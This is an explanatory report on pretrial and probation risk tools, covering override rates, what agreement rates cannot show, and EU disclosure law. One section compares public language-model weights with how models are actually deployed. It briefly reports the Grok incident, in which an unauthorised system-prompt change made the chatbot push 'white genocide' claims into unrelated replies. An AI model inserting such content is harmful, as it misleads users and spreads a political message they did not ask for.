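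Researchers also need to know when the grid changed. If supervision in a county rises after June, they cannot otherwise tell whether defendants' scores went up or the policy team moved a few boxes in the grid. Such changes are normal, because APPR encourages teams to revise their matrices as results come in and resources grow or shrink. Each change creates a new L, so a study that pools cases from before and after it will describe a mixture of two policies that was never in force.

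The most useful record would also show whom a change affected. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services compared the November 2020 and August 2025 models of a separate tool, which it uses to assign housing to homeless people. Women made up 34 per cent of people with a score of 10 under the old model and 24 per cent under the new one. The department attributed the shift to men's greater risk of homelessness, which the new model takes into account. A policy team could compare its old and new matrices in the same way, by running last year's scores through both and publishing how many people change level.

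## When people follow the tool and when they override it

If the hypothetical 30-year-old faced a felony charge in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, his scores of 3 and 4 would lead to a recommendation of release with the third of four levels of monitoring. Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues (2021) report in *The Public Safety Assessment, Preventive Detention, and Rebuttable Presumptions in Bernalillo County* that judges there set the recommended conditions in about 82 per cent of cases with that recommendation. The judge's decision is J, the final step in the notation above, and neither a formula nor a matrix can determine it.

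An override is a decision by staff or a judge that departs from what the tool or its local rules recommend. Some overrides are compulsory, such as San Francisco's automatic exclusion of people charged with robbery. These are set in advance, so two officers who follow the rule will reach the same result. They may differ on discretionary overrides, which are up to the person handling the case. A researcher will count a compulsory override as a departure when comparing decisions with the score, but as compliance when comparing them with the local rules.

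An upward override is stricter than the recommendation, and a downward one is more lenient. In the 13,261 Bernalillo cases that Ferguson and colleagues examined, judges followed the recommendation in 78.1 per cent, were stricter in 12.4 per cent and were more lenient in 9.5 per cent.

These figures treat large and small departures alike. Judges went below the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases at the first monitoring level, which involves little more than reminders of court dates. The figures also leave out 1,873 cases in which prosecutors asked for detention, because the judge who sets conditions cannot set them in those cases. If all of them counted as departures, the agreement rate would fall to 68 per cent. That is a lower limit, since the county's matrix itself allows for detention at the highest scores.

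### Why agreement does not measure influence

In 2023 and 2024, Dutch probation officers' final judgement of a person's risk matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases, almost the same rate as for the Bernalillo judges. That figure is equally compatible with OxRec having largely determined what the officers wrote and with its having had no effect.

Suppose two probation offices each sort 100 people into high and low risk. Staff in Office A ignore the tool's score and form their own view. Staff in Office B copy the score except in 22 cases where a written policy requires the other category. Without the tool, they would toss a coin in the remaining 78 cases.

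| Number of people out of 100 | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgement matches the tool | 78 | 78 |
| Would have matched if staff had never seen the score | 78 | 39 |
| Judgement changed because of the score | 0 | 39 |

Both offices would report an agreement rate of 78 per cent, although the tool changes nothing in Office A. In Office B it determines the outcome of every case that staff are free to decide, including the 39 in which the coin would have landed the same way.

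Let a be the agreement rate when staff see the score, and a₀ the rate at which the same staff would have agreed with a score they never saw. If the score only ever moves people into agreement with it, then

influence = a − a₀

An agreement rate measures how often staff decisions match the tool (a), but not how often they would have matched without it (a₀). With a at 78 per cent, the tool's influence could be anywhere from zero to 78 percentage points. Finding a₀ requires a comparison, such as a randomised trial, a period before the tool was introduced, or a judgement that staff record before they see the score. The Dutch inspectors had none of these, and they accept in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that they cannot establish whether officers would have judged differently without OxRec.

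### How the Dutch service encouraged agreement

The service tells officers in its training material that OxRec supplements their judgement and that they may depart from it, but the working arrangements discourage them from doing so. Officers have to complete OxRec for everyone they assess, and the software prompts them for their own final judgement immediately after showing them the result. The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. The result also goes into the advisory report automatically, so officers who doubt it cannot quietly leave it out.

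An officer who disagrees with OxRec has to give reasons. The training podcast compared unaided judgement to tossing a coin and advised officers not to disregard OxRec, so it is unlikely to have encouraged them to disagree.

The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, said it left them with less to think about and justify, and sometimes let it decide a doubtful case. Others said they still had to write a full justification and could depart from the result. Five interviews are too few to tell which attitude is more common.

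A statistical study by researchers at VU Amsterdam, which the inspectors cite, found that the OxRec score and the person's offending history best explained officers' final judgements. For violent reoffending, the score was the strongest factor. This fits with officers following the tool but, like the agreement rate, doesn't show that they did. OxRec's inputs include earlier violence, so an officer who took violence seriously would tend to agree with the score even without looking at it.

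The service's own error provides a better test. When it corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, estimates for people who had not been detained fell, although the people being assessed were presumably much the same. If officers' final judgements of such people fell at the same time, the size of the drop would indicate how closely officers had been following the score. The test needs only the scores and judgements from a few months before and after the correction, though it would be less reliable if managers had warned staff about the error.

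### Kentucky before and after a recommendation

Kentucky provides the comparison that the Netherlands lacks. The state has used a pretrial risk tool since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version used from March 2011, which had twelve questions and a maximum score of 24 points. Scores up to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges saw the risk label but not the score. In June 2011 the legislature recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum defendants must pay to leave jail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. The formula and the thresholds stayed the same, so the main change was to L.

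The law professor Megan Stevenson first studied the effects. The Intercept (2020), a news site, reports that in her 2018 study the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site.

In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, but the rate rose by only 4. The 4-point rise is smaller than the 13-point change partly because the two figures count different things. Some defendants who would once have paid bail now went home without paying, which did not add to the number released.

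In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), the economist Alex Albright isolates the effect of the recommendation itself with two comparisons. The first compares low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after June 2011. High-risk cases never got a recommendation, so they indicate what would have happened to the others without one. The second uses only cases close to the line between 13 and 14 points, where defendants are nearly alike but only those below the line get the recommendation.

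Before the law, judges already chose no money bail in 32 per cent of low- and moderate-risk cases. This is a₀, the rate at which their decisions matched the later recommendation before it was introduced. Albright estimates that the law added 10 to 15 percentage points, which would bring agreement to between 42 and 47 per cent. Judges therefore rejected the recommendation more often than they followed it, yet it had a large and measurable influence. OxRec has a higher agreement rate, 78 per cent, but nobody has shown that it influences decisions to a similar degree.

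The new law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the effect might have come from judges looking at it for the first time. The revised paper, Albright (2025), addresses this by examining the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in decisions there suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in cases near the high-risk line.

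Another check uses people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a tool that they were low risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if someone they released then committed a crime. The data fit this explanation well, although they record what judges did and not why. Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the agency removed its release recommendations. That agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the Kentucky evidence better isolates the effect of the recommendation.

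A randomised trial measures a₀ most directly, because the judge decides some cases without seeing the tool's report. Imai and colleagues ran such a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and published early results in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023). In those results, giving the judge the PSA made little overall difference to the decisions. A county where the tool makes little difference could still report a high agreement rate, as Office A does. This single trial doesn't overturn the Kentucky result, but it shows why an effect found in one court can't be assumed in another.

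### Who benefits from a recommendation

Albright's 2024 version also compares Black and white defendants with identical scores. The lenient recommendation helped Black defendants less, so the gap in lenient bail between the two groups widened after the reform. The main reason was that judges who served areas with more Black defendants were less likely than other judges to respond to the recommendation.

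Such a gap can arise even if each judge treats both groups alike, as in the earlier example of a strict and a lenient county, so training judges to be even-handed might not close it. The abstract and outline of Albright's 2025 version no longer include the race comparison, so for now its source is the earlier draft.

Judges sentencing people for felonies in Virginia also departed from a risk tool unevenly. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores led to longer sentences for people who scored high and shorter ones for people who scored low. However, judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rates as high risk largely because of their age. Judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper. Stevenson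 and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the tool reduced reoffending.

Judges' leniency towards young defendants is hard to call a mistake. Courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less, and a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence undeserved. An override rate doesn't distinguish this judge's decision from that of a judge who misjudges the risk.

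### Whether overrides improve decisions

Pretrial release is a better place to test accuracy because the law there limits judges to one aim, preventing missed hearings and new crimes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to adopt a pretrial risk tool.

Their method compares each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them fail by missing court or getting arrested. Someone relying on the tool alone would have released the 80 people with the lowest scores. If 13 of those would have failed, the judge's overrides made matters worse, and if 18 would have failed, the overrides helped. The number released is held fixed so that the comparison measures a judge's skill in choosing whom to release, without penalizing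 a preference for releasing more people.

The judge will have detained some of the 80 defendants the tool would release, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimate this using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Other judges released some defendants with similar scores, and the economists extrapolate from what those defendants did.

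In one study, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so an agreement rate could not have distinguished the two groups. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. When surveyed, they gave more importance to demographic factors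 such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results lend some support to the Dutch podcast's comparison to a coin toss, though they concern judges' overrides in one American city, whereas the podcast was about the unaided judgement of Dutch probation officers. They also show the drawback of making that comparison to everyone. A manager who discourages all overrides will prevent many bad ones, but will also deter the minority who know something useful.

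Simpler comparisons of outcomes can mislead. In Bernalillo County, 17.5 per cent of defendants faced a new charge when the judge followed the recommendation, 21.4 per cent when the judge was stricter and 14.8 per cent when the judge was more lenient. Ferguson and colleagues conclude at one point that following the PSA "produced the best results", but in their own figures the rate was lowest when judges were more lenient. The figures also do not prove that leniency works. Judges may have correctly chosen safer people for leniency and riskier people for closer supervision, or the extra conditions may themselves have caused some people to fail.

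A technical fault made the Allegheny Family Screening Tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so hotline staff in Allegheny County saw incorrect scores on some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied these calls in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it in general.

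This is more encouraging than the Dutch case, in which the errors went unnoticed for seven years. The difference may be that hotline workers in Allegheny County knew the details of the allegation and had seen the tool working properly, while Dutch officers had never seen OxRec without the errors.

### Departures that the records hide

All these studies depend on accurate records of the recommendation and the decision. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, gives reasons to doubt that the records are always accurate. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most research on overrides concerns judges, but pretrial officers prepare the report that judges read, and they can depart from the tool before the case reaches a courtroom.

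Virginia lets officers override the recommendation if they justify it in writing, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15 per cent of cases. Some officers get round the limit by keeping the recommendation but adding a note to the court about aggravating or mitigating circumstances. One officer described going back to the questions about employment and drug use when a defendant was borderline, and changing the answers to see whether the recommendation changed. It did in a few cases, and the officer sometimes kept the new answer. The record then shows that the officer followed the tool, and no adherence study will count the override because it has moved from J to R.

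Officers overrode the tool for different reasons. Some thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail, although the tool doesn't predict self-harm. Others feared being blamed if a person accused of rape or child abuse went on to offend. One officer said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". A recommendation to release shields a judge from blame, in the mechanism Albright describes, but it can leave the officer who passes it on feeling exposed. One agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the software had generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

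When officers depart from the tool, they can also distort figures about judges. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, studied 8,486 people in a large county in the south-eastern United States in 2017 and 2018. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 53 per cent of cases.

| | Judge detained | Judge released |
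|---|---|---|
| Officer recommended detention | 2,984 | 3,635 |
| Officer recommended release | 352 | 1,515 |

Nearly all the departures were downward. Judges released 55 per cent of the people officers wanted to detain, and detained only 19 per cent of those officers wanted to release. Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. Bechtel and colleagues cite one study of a Virginia risk tool in another south-eastern district, where judges followed the recommendation in fewer than half of cases and tended to be stricter.

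However, the recommendations in this table came from pretrial officers. The county's release conditions matrix never recommends detention, but officers recommended it for 78 per cent of people, including 52 per cent of those with the best possible failure-to-appear score. A judge who overrode an officer and released someone may well have followed the PSA more closely than the officer did. The 53 per cent therefore measures how often judges agreed with officers, and is weak evidence of how closely either followed the tool.

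The rate also hides a racial difference. Judges agreed with officers about equally often for white defendants (54 per cent) and for Black, Indigenous and other defendants of colour (53 per cent). But officers had recommended detention for 66 per cent of white defendants and 80 per cent of defendants of colour, so similar rates of agreement still led to unequal detention. Judges detained 28 per cent of white defendants and 41 per cent of defendants of colour.

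Among released people whose cases had ended, 17.1 per cent of those released against the officer's recommendation had a new arrest, compared with 7.1 per cent of those released in line with it. A higher rate is to be expected in the first group, because officers had wanted to detain everyone in it. Once the researchers took scores, age and other characteristics into account, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

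A judge recorded as agreeing with the tool may also have decided first and used the score afterwards as a justification. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to legitimate punitive decisions while under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who decides to detain someone and then cites a high score belongs in Office A, even if the transcript suggests otherwise.

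### The tool as a yardstick

A defender of risk tools could reply that human discretion was always opaque. Before these tools existed, a judge who set an unaffordable bail left little record that anyone could compare with other cases. A recommendation at least provides a baseline for measuring each departure, and a public formula lets outsiders measure it. This argument is strong because researchers have relied on such baselines. Stevenson could show that Kentucky's judges were returning to their old habits because there were recommendations to compare their decisions with. Angelova and colleagues needed the scores to find out which judges' instincts were worth trusting.

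Researchers can compare judges' decisions with a risk score without showing anyone the score. They can calculate it from the case files afterwards, as earlier studies did when they compared algorithms with bail judges working alone. This keeps most of the score's value as a benchmark and avoids changing the behaviour it is meant to measure. Showing judges the score therefore has to be justified by better decisions, and the evidence for those is mixed. The recommendation in Kentucky changed decisions for a while, the trial in Wisconsin found little effect, and in the mid-Atlantic city most overrides made decisions worse.

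Outsiders can also judge overrides only if someone keeps records, which a published formula does not provide. They need the tool's original recommendation, the direction of the departure, the reason for it and what happened next, preferably broken down by decision-maker. Virginia's written justifications supply some of this, but its cap on overrides gives officers a motive to depart from the tool in ways that are not recorded.

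The tool's risk category, against which overrides are measured, may also be wrong. Dutch officers departed from OxRec's category in 22 per cent of cases while the software was using the wrong formulas. Some of them may have been correcting its errors, but the statistics show only that they disagreed with the tool.

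## What public weights leave unsaid about a deployed language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Its weights are the numbers it uses to make these predictions, and its developer sets them during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can download the file and run the model. Many customers instead pay a hosting company to run it for them and exchange text with it through an API, a connection between two pieces of software.

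The public learns less about how officials treat people from a language model's published weights than from the PSA's published formula, because more of what affects that treatment lies outside the published file.

### What else determines the answer

Suppose a pretrial office uses a model with public weights to read the hypothetical 30-year-old's file and rate his risk of missing court from 1 to 10. The weights are one of eight things that affect what happens to him.

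| Part of the deployment | What it settles | Nearest counterpart in a points-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How likely each next token is, given the text so far | The formula |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the deployer adds to every request | The scoring manual and local rules |
| Retrieved documents | Which records the software puts in front of the model | The recorded input |
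| Tools | Which searches and other programs the model can use | Database connections that fill in the factors |
| Sampling settings | How the software picks a token from the probabilities | None |
| Numerical compression | How precisely the computer stores the weights | Coefficients in the code that differ from the published ones |
| Filters | Which requests and answers the software blocks, and at what threshold | Thresholds and automatic exclusions |
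| Staff | What happens after the answer | Overrides by officers and judges |

The comparison is weakest in the first row. Anyone can use the PSA's points sheet to foresee how a change in the man's record would affect his scores, but nobody can do this with 405 billion weights. The most practical way to learn how the model would rate him is to run it on his file, change a detail and run it again. Glenn Rodríguez investigated his COMPAS score in much the same way, without the weights. Someone with public weights can run far more trials than he could, but still has to discover the model's behaviour case by case.

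The PSA's formula also lists the criteria for judging a defendant. A general-purpose model has no such list, so the office has to write its criteria into the system prompt or let the model apply whatever it picked up in training. One office might tell the model to disregard pending charges, while another tells it to treat them as a warning sign. In a points-based tool, that difference would require changing the formula, but here both offices could truthfully say that they use the same public model.

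### When only the instructions change

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, shows how much a prompt can change a chatbot's replies. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, when someone asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it replied with a discussion of attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song.

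xAI blamed a change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. In the company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised. The replies stopped within a few hours. If that account is right, somebody altered the chatbot's behaviour across the whole service without retraining the model, and a public copy of its weights would have shown no trace of the change.

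The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review each revision. But xAI later had to undo prompt changes, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports.

Publishing a prompt is still useful because it is in ordinary language. A defendant who read that the office's model must ignore undecided charges would learn more about his own case than he could from the weights. But he couldn't be sure that the model obeys the instruction, or that the office is running what it published, which the Dutch probation service was not doing with OxRec.

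### Chance and rounding near a threshold

Unlike the PSA, which always gives the same scores for the same answers, a language model may give different responses to the same prompt. This is because the weights produce only a probability for each possible token, and the software then picks one.

Suppose the office supervises everyone the model rates 7 or higher. For the hypothetical man, the model gives "7" a probability of 60 per cent and "6" a probability of 40 per cent. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the software favours the likelier token. The chance that he gets a 7 is

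p = 0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

| Temperature | Chance of a 7, and so of supervision |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 55% |

Another common setting, top-p, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest before the draw. At 0.5 the software would keep only the 7, and at 0.95 it would keep both ratings. An office could therefore change the man's chance of supervision from 60 per cent to 100 per cent by editing one number in a settings file.

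Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. It can slightly shift the probabilities the model gives to each rating. If it turned 60 and 40 per cent into 49 and 51, an office that always takes the most likely rating would give the man a 6 and no supervision. The same shift wouldn't change the rating of a defendant whose probabilities were 95 and 5, so the effect depends on how many people have two ratings that are almost equally likely.

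Sometimes the developer compresses a model before any host runs it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the page accompanying one of the Chinese developer's public models, describes a model that already uses four-bit numbers, which allow only 16 different values. Sampling settings can vary even within one developer's tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives results at a temperature of 1.0 throughout, but with a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for tasks in which the model works as an agent.

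### The same weights at different companies

Public weights are valuable for checking what a hosting company sells, because an outsider can run the original model and compare the two. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one company.

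A single pair of answers proves little, because even the original model rarely writes the same thing twice. The researchers therefore collected an average of ten answers to each prompt and compared the two collections. One task was to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and for the smaller models they also used coding problems and general instructions. For any two answers to the same prompt, they measured how many positions contained the same character. Let A_MM be the average match between two answers from Meta's weights, A_HH the average between two answers from the host, and A_MH the average between one of each. The distance between the two sources is

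D = A_MM + A_HH − 2 × A_MH

If the host is running the original model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If the host has altered the model, answers from the same source will tend to be more alike than answers from different sources, and D will rise. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed significantly from those of both the full-precision weights and a commonly used 16-bit version.

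Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on the Wikipedia task its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could affect the answers. Fireworks AI mentioned a form of caching, and Together AI mentioned quantization.

Together's endpoints passed every test, and Liang is a co-founder of the company. The researchers declared this interest and withheld the results from all the providers until publication. They also released their code, so anyone who suspects favouritism can repeat the tests, each of which cost less than a dollar.

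Failing the test does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are worse. On the coding problems, the distance between two sources explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. The test can also miss alterations to a model. In simulations with known alterations, its median detection rate was 77.4 per cent, and it was weaker when comparing characters, which it had to do for the commercial endpoints.

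Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* found large differences between hosts of Moonshot's models in November 2025, by which time the companies tested in 2024 could have changed their systems. Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those from its own service. It looked at tool calls, which are the model's instructions to other software, such as to run a search. The table gives some of the results for the model Kimi K2 0905.

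| Host | Tool calls | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call a tool | Calls in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 84% on average, in repeat runs | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

The agreement measure, F1, is twice the number of requests on which both services called a tool, divided by the total number of calls they made. Nebius made 644 calls and Moonshot's service made 1,274, so an F1 of 50.6 per cent implies about 0.506 × (644 + 1,274) / 2 = 485 shared calls. The model at Nebius therefore called a tool on only about 38 per cent of the requests where Moonshot's service did. With another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the host Chutes called tools too often, making 3,657 calls to Moonshot's 1,958.

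Moonshot listed 14 deployments of K2 0905 other than its own. Twelve reached its 80 per cent standard for when to call a tool, but six of those got the format wrong in roughly a quarter of their calls. In the pretrial office, the tool might be a search of court records. A model that skipped the search, or sent a request the database couldn't read, might rate the man without his record.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in the results because it competes with these hosts, and it uses its own service as the standard. A host that calls tools on different requests than Moonshot does isn't necessarily making worse choices. The format errors are harder to dismiss, since the required format doesn't depend on Moonshot's preferences. Moonshot also published half of the test requests, so hosts can check their own results.

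Some of the causes lie in ordinary software around the model. Moonshot advised hosts to update their software and to add a component that forces the output into the required format. Its own service also renames the labels on earlier tool calls before the model reads them, a correction that isn't in the weights. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its makers' post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with the public K2 weights. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls with no format errors, but the post calls the performance of the first attempt on vLLM "broken".

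Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, traces many odd benchmark results to hosts and users choosing the wrong sampling settings. The company began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model is in thinking mode. After testing various other providers, it concluded that differences from its own service were "widespread". Its newer set of checks includes long mathematical answers, because short tests can miss damage from compression. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, far more work than running a few reference cases through a tool like OxRec.

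Neither Gao and colleagues nor Moonshot asked a model to rate people, so their figures can't show how many defendants would change category if the host changed. They do show that a model's name, and even its published weights, aren't enough for an outsider to tell which system produced an answer. An office that downloads the weights and runs them itself faces the same difficulties, because it becomes the host.

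### What developers disclose about use

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* distinguishes openness from transparency, which people often confuse. A model is open if its weights are public, while a company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured the transparency of 13 companies by scoring each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses its largest government contracts or the model's size.

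The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be due to a stricter test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers tightened others. The differences between topics within the 2025 edition are more informative. Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their main model. The averages below compare the published scores of those five with those of the other eight.

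| Topic | Five companies with public weights | Eight companies without |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model | 80% | 13% |
| Usage data | 20% | 28% |
| Impact, including who uses the model and in which products | 34% | 25% |

Companies that publish weights disclose far more about the model than other companies do, but only about as much about its use. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored 75 per cent on information about the model and zero on usage data. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, scored 60 per cent on usage data, partly because it had published an analysis of a million conversations. The groups are small, so one company can change an average a lot. Without IBM, the average usage score for companies with public weights would be 5 per cent.

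Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the companies with public weights did better overall and in each of the index's three broad areas. The table is consistent with this, because only five of the 36 indicators on what happens after release cover usage data.

Even if a company scored high, a defendant would learn little about the model as a pretrial office uses it. A company earns the point for system prompts by disclosing its default prompt for just one of the channels through which it offers the model. That indicator doesn't cover a prompt that the office writes itself. The indicator on quantization covers a company's five main channels, which may not include the host that the office uses.

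IBM's total of 95 was the highest in the index's history, but IBM disclosed that it lacks information from its business customers about how much they use the model and for what. Wan and colleagues generally give credit when a company admits such a gap and names who holds the missing information, which is fair because developers often can't see what their customers do. But a probation service can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own computers without telling DeepSeek, so nothing DeepSeek publishes could show which prompt the service wrote or what rating it treats as high.

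## What the law requires deployers to disclose

A legal duty to disclose how officials use a tool has to fall on the deployer, because the developer often doesn't know how they use it. European law has begun to create such duties through two court rulings on credit scores and the AI Act. Two American laws instead require officials to test their tools repeatedly and publish the results.

### The right to an explanation

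A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

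An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule. The court responsible for enforcing the ruling did not know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how.

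Sending the person affected the algorithm would not be enough. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view, and the judges reasoned that they can't do this without understanding the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every calculation step gives most people that understanding. The judges suggested telling the person how much different data would have changed the result.

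For the hypothetical 30-year-old, such an explanation could be one sentence saying that without the pending charge, he would have scored 2 and 2 instead of 3 and 4. Glenn Rodríguez had to compare forms with other prisoners to learn something similar about question 19. The method's weakness is that the deployer chooses the variations. A company could truthfully describe the effect of changing an undisputed entry and leave out the doubtful entry that mattered.

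The word "actually" makes this duty stricter than a duty to publish a formula. If the Dutch probation service had copied OxRec's published formulas into a letter, it would have described a calculation that its software was not doing. Results from the live software might have exposed the fault, because a lawyer might well have questioned them. For example, a man who had not been detained and whose total was zero would have learned that a year in prison would have cut his estimated risk from 55.5 to 43.9 per cent, leaving aside the coefficient for length of detention.

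Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets, but the customer still has no guarantee of seeing the weights. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin judges did not require Northpointe to show its weights to anyone.

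### When a score counts as a decision

The right to this explanation depends on the GDPR's definition of an automated decision, which covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. That left a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A bank that refused a loan did not know how the score worked, while the agency that calculated the score could say it had not made the decision.

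The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in SCHUFA (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The same reasoning could matter a great deal for risk tools, since a probation service typically calculates the score and a judge decides. But anyone relying on that reasoning would have to show that officials draw strongly on the score, which they couldn't do from OxRec's agreement rate.

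Criminal justice also has its own data protection law, Directive 2016/680, which applies when police, prosecutors and similar authorities handle data to prevent or punish crime. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but its list of what a person can ask to see does not include the logic behind those decisions. It isn't always obvious which law governs a given tool. For example, the Dutch service's public description of OxRec cites the GDPR as the tool's legal basis.

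Even where the GDPR applies, each person has to exercise the right individually, which requires knowing about the tool and asking. If a thousand people did so, the answers they received would remain private, and the public still would not know how often the tool is wrong or which groups it affects most.

### The AI Act's duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, including those that assess for law enforcement how likely a person is to offend or reoffend. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed many of these duties. The table gives the main duties that concern use, with their dates. The duties are drawn from the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* and on the European Commission's website, and the dates follow from the amending regulation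 on EUR-Lex.

| Duty | What it involves | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | The deployer must follow the provider's instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| Input data | A deployer that controls the data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs | The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
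| Notice | The deployer must tell people that it is using the system on them, but law enforcement follows Directive 2016/680 | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Before first use, public bodies must describe the process, the people affected, the risks and the human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Registration | Public authorities must register their use in an EU database | 2 August 2026 |
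| Explanation | A person can ask the deployer what role the system played in a decision | 2 August 2026 |

The last two dates are earlier because of where the duties appear in the Act. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Registration is in the fifth section and the right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so by the wording of the Act both kept the original date. But the two duties may have little effect before December 2027, because the rule for which systems count as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

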